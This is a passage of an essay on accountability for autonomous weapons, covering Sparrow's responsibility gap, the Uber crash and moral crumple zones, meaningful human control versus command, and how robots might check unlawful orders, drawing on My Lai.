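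Robert Sparrow, who later co-wrote the minotaur paper, applied this to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers are not to blame if they warned the army that the machine might make choices nobody could foresee. The more the aircraft decides for itself, the less fair it is to blame the officer who launched it. Punishing the machine makes no sense. Sparrow thought that in a just war it must be possible to fairly hold somebody responsible for each death, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong. He compared them to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but not mature enough to bear the blame.

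One reply is that people always decide to deploy the weapon. Hepworth and colleagues argue that a chain of human decisions leads up to any use of an autonomous system, so a chain of responsibility is always present. An officer who launches an aircraft known to be unpredictable has risked other people's lives and can answer for it. This reply works well against Sparrow's example, because an army that sends out a machine which might bomb surrendering soldiers has plainly been reckless. It works less well in the culvert case, where ten people may each have made a reasonable decision and none of them may be at fault.

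In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that sometimes nobody will be to blame for a robot's killing, and say this is not always wrong. Engineers design bridges to a standard that leaves a small risk of collapse, and if the standard was fair and the builders met it, a collapse may be nobody's fault. An army could likewise limit how often a weapon may hit the wrong target, and blame would fall on anyone who set the limit too loosely or used a weapon that exceeded it. The comparison is weakest on consent, because people who drive across a bridge benefit from it and can vote for the government that regulates it, while farm workers in an enemy's country have no say in the error rate of the robots above them.

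Similar gaps in accountability occur in war without robots. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. People chose the target and fired the guns. The military disciplined 16 personnel but prosecuted none, because it found that nobody had intended to hit a hospital. In *War Torts* (2016), the lawyer Rebecca Crootof proposed that states pay for serious harm by autonomous weapons whether or not anyone was at fault. This would help the families at the culvert and give armies a financial reason to buy more accurate software, but it would not give the families a person to blame.

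Given these replies, the gap remains only where everyone was careful and the error was unforeseeable, so Sparrow's conclusion that armies may never use such weapons is too strong. But it should be hard for an army to claim that an error was unforeseeable. After the first strike on men with pipes, the army knows that its software can make this mistake, and whoever deploys the same software again must answer for that decision.

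### The operator who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries about the opposite injustice, in which the nearest operator takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares this operator to the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver, because blaming the operator shields the technology and its designers. Elish found this pattern in accounts of the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of an Air France airliner into the Atlantic.

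A road death shows how legal blame can fall on the person supervising an autonomous machine. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Uber's software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the company had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while that software was driving. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She bore some of the blame because she had been looking at her phone, but Uber had given her a job in which almost nothing happened for hours.

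The officer with 12 teams could easily receive the same treatment. The log would show that the officer pressed "approve" after 40 seconds, which can seem like plenty of time in a courtroom a year later. It would probably not show the other requests that were waiting, unless designers made it record them. The records in the Senate committee's draft would cover the machine's data and logic, but investigators would also need to know how many requests the officer had, what the screen showed, and who set the rate of requests.

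An army that wants to avoid this injustice could require a named senior officer to sign off on the number of teams and the maximum rate of requests. If the rate proved too high for anyone to manage, that officer would have to explain it.

### Control or command

Diplomats and campaigners have long argued that weapons should stay under "meaningful human control". No definition has won general agreement, and the experts who meet in Geneva now prefer "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Hepworth and colleagues draw on earlier reviews for four elements that most definitions share:

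- operators have the training and information to make informed decisions;
- they have the means and the time to intervene;
- testing has shown the weapon to be predictable and reliable;
- a system of accountability covers its whole life, from design to disposal.

The officer with 12 teams does not have enough time to check every request carefully. Careful checks took 100 seconds at the culvert, so an officer who should be busy no more than 70 per cent of the time can make one such decision about every 143 seconds. If each team sends a request every 15 minutes, the officer can handle six teams. Meaningful control is therefore possible in this example with half as many teams per officer, but it is not possible for teams that have lost their link.

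Hepworth and colleagues see a contradiction in buying autonomous machines and then supervising them so closely that they cannot act alone. They propose "meaningful human command", which extends mission command to machines. They took the term from Kate Devitt, who introduced it in 2023 with a somewhat different meaning. She modelled it on the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they would accept if they could no longer speak. A commander would similarly set a weapon's limits in advance, as Petraeus and Flanagan also propose.

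Suppose the officer lets the 12 teams strike armoured vehicles in a marked corridor without asking, but requires them to ask about everything else. If this permission covers nine in ten of the requests they would otherwise make, the officer sees about five an hour and has 12 minutes for each, which is ample for a case like the men at the culvert. But the teams then carry out about 43 strikes an hour that nobody examines individually. If 5 per cent of those are mistakes, the robots hit about two wrong targets an hour.

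Whether that is acceptable depends on what could be in the corridor. If it is open ground that civilians left weeks ago, most of the mistakes will be strikes on wrecks and decoys. If it includes a road that tractors use, the officer should have foreseen that one might be hit. The officer now makes the judgement the law requires when drawing the corridor, and a court could reasonably ask how carefully he or she drew it. Advance permission to shoot "men with rocket launchers" would be much harder to defend, because the doubt is about whether these particular men are carrying rocket launchers.

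Command, which lets unmanned teams fire without the officer's approval, therefore suits attacks on objects in places without civilians, while attacks on people call for control, which requires that approval first. Most armies would need both in the same mission, so the officer would have to know at every moment which teams may fire without approval.

Command also includes responsibility, which a robot cannot take on. A lieutenant whom a captain leaves free to decide becomes responsible for those decisions and knows it, while a machine takes over only the deciding. The officer who delegates to a machine therefore answers for more decisions than under close control, while taking part in fewer of them. Hepworth and colleagues are right that a human decision always precedes the machine's, but an army would still have to name the person who made it before the mission starts.

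### An unlawful order with nobody to refuse it

The rob
errors described so far were unintentional, but an officer can also order a crime. On 16 March 1968, American soldiers of C Company entered the Vietnamese village of My Lai. Dozens of their comrades had been killed or wounded, and faulty intelligence had led them to expect an enemy unit. They found mostly old men, women and children, and killed between 175 and 500 of them. Lieutenant William Calley, who led one of the platoons, took part in the killing and ordered his men to join in.

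Some of Calley's soldiers refused to shoot. Warrant Officer Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, saw the killing from the air, landed several times and confronted Calley (Probasco and Jang, 2025, *Military AI*). He then went to get civilians out of a bunker, and told his crew to fire on the American soldiers if they shot at him or the villagers. He also reported the killing, and a superior ordered a ceasefire.

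A court martial convicted Calley of murdering 22 people. It rejected his defence that he had followed orders, because anyone would know that an order to kill unresisting civilians was illegal. Another court martial acquitted his company commander, Captain Ernest Medina. The judge had told the jury that Medina was responsible for his men's crimes only if he actually knew of them, whereas under the Rome Statute it is enough that a commander should have known.

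Probasco and Jang ask whether a drone could do what Thompson did. They do not think it is possible today, but infantry already train with drones overhead, and companies advertise software to distinguish unarmed civilians from fighters. The drone's role would depend on how much it may decide and how easily soldiers can ignore it. If it only relays pictures, it is a tool. If it tells a lieutenant that the people in the ditch are civilians and that he should stop shooting, it is a coach. If it threatens to shoot him unless he stops, it is an enforcer. A drone that reports him to headquarters is somewhere between a coach and an enforcer, because he can still ignore it but will face consequences.

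A coach might have helped some of the soldiers at My Lai who were unsure or frightened. Calley told Thompson to mind his own business, and he would probably have dismissed a drone too, or shot it down. An enforcer would be harder to ignore, but if its software misclassified a hard fight in a village as a massacre, it would open fire on its own side. An enemy who learned what triggers it could also try to provoke it. The drone that reports is the most practical of these, as long as the report includes video that a person can check before acting on it.

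Replacing the soldiers with robots removes some of the causes of such a massacre. Robots do not grieve for dead friends or want revenge, and the roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that they might one day obey the law of war more reliably than people do. My Lai is also evidence against relying on junior leaders, since Lieutenant Calley gave the orders. But he needed other people to carry them out, and every one of them could refuse, hesitate or talk about it later. An officer with 12 robot teams could order the same crime without needing anyone else to carry it out, and the robots would not hesitate unless somebody had designed them to.

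Designers could make the robots refuse to fire at people whom the software classes as civilians or prisoners. The software will sometimes be wrong, so someone would need to be able to override a refusal, but that person must not be the officer who gave the order, since the order may be unlawful. Requiring a second officer to agree would restore part of the check that existed in Calley's platoon, where soldiers could refuse his orders, though two officers who share an office and a commander may be slow to contradict each other.

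The people who launch and repair the robots could also refuse, if they knew what the machines were doing. Hugh Thompson could intervene at My Lai because he saw the civilians in the ditch himself, but most of these people would see only a vehicle leave with full ammunition and return with less.

Reporting should be easier to preserve than refusal, because robots record what they see. But a record is useful only if it reaches someone who wants to know. The Army tried to cover up the My Lai massacre, and the public learned of it more than a year later. A robot unit's video and orders could go automatically to a military lawyer outside the unit's chain of command, where the officer who gave the orders could not delete them.
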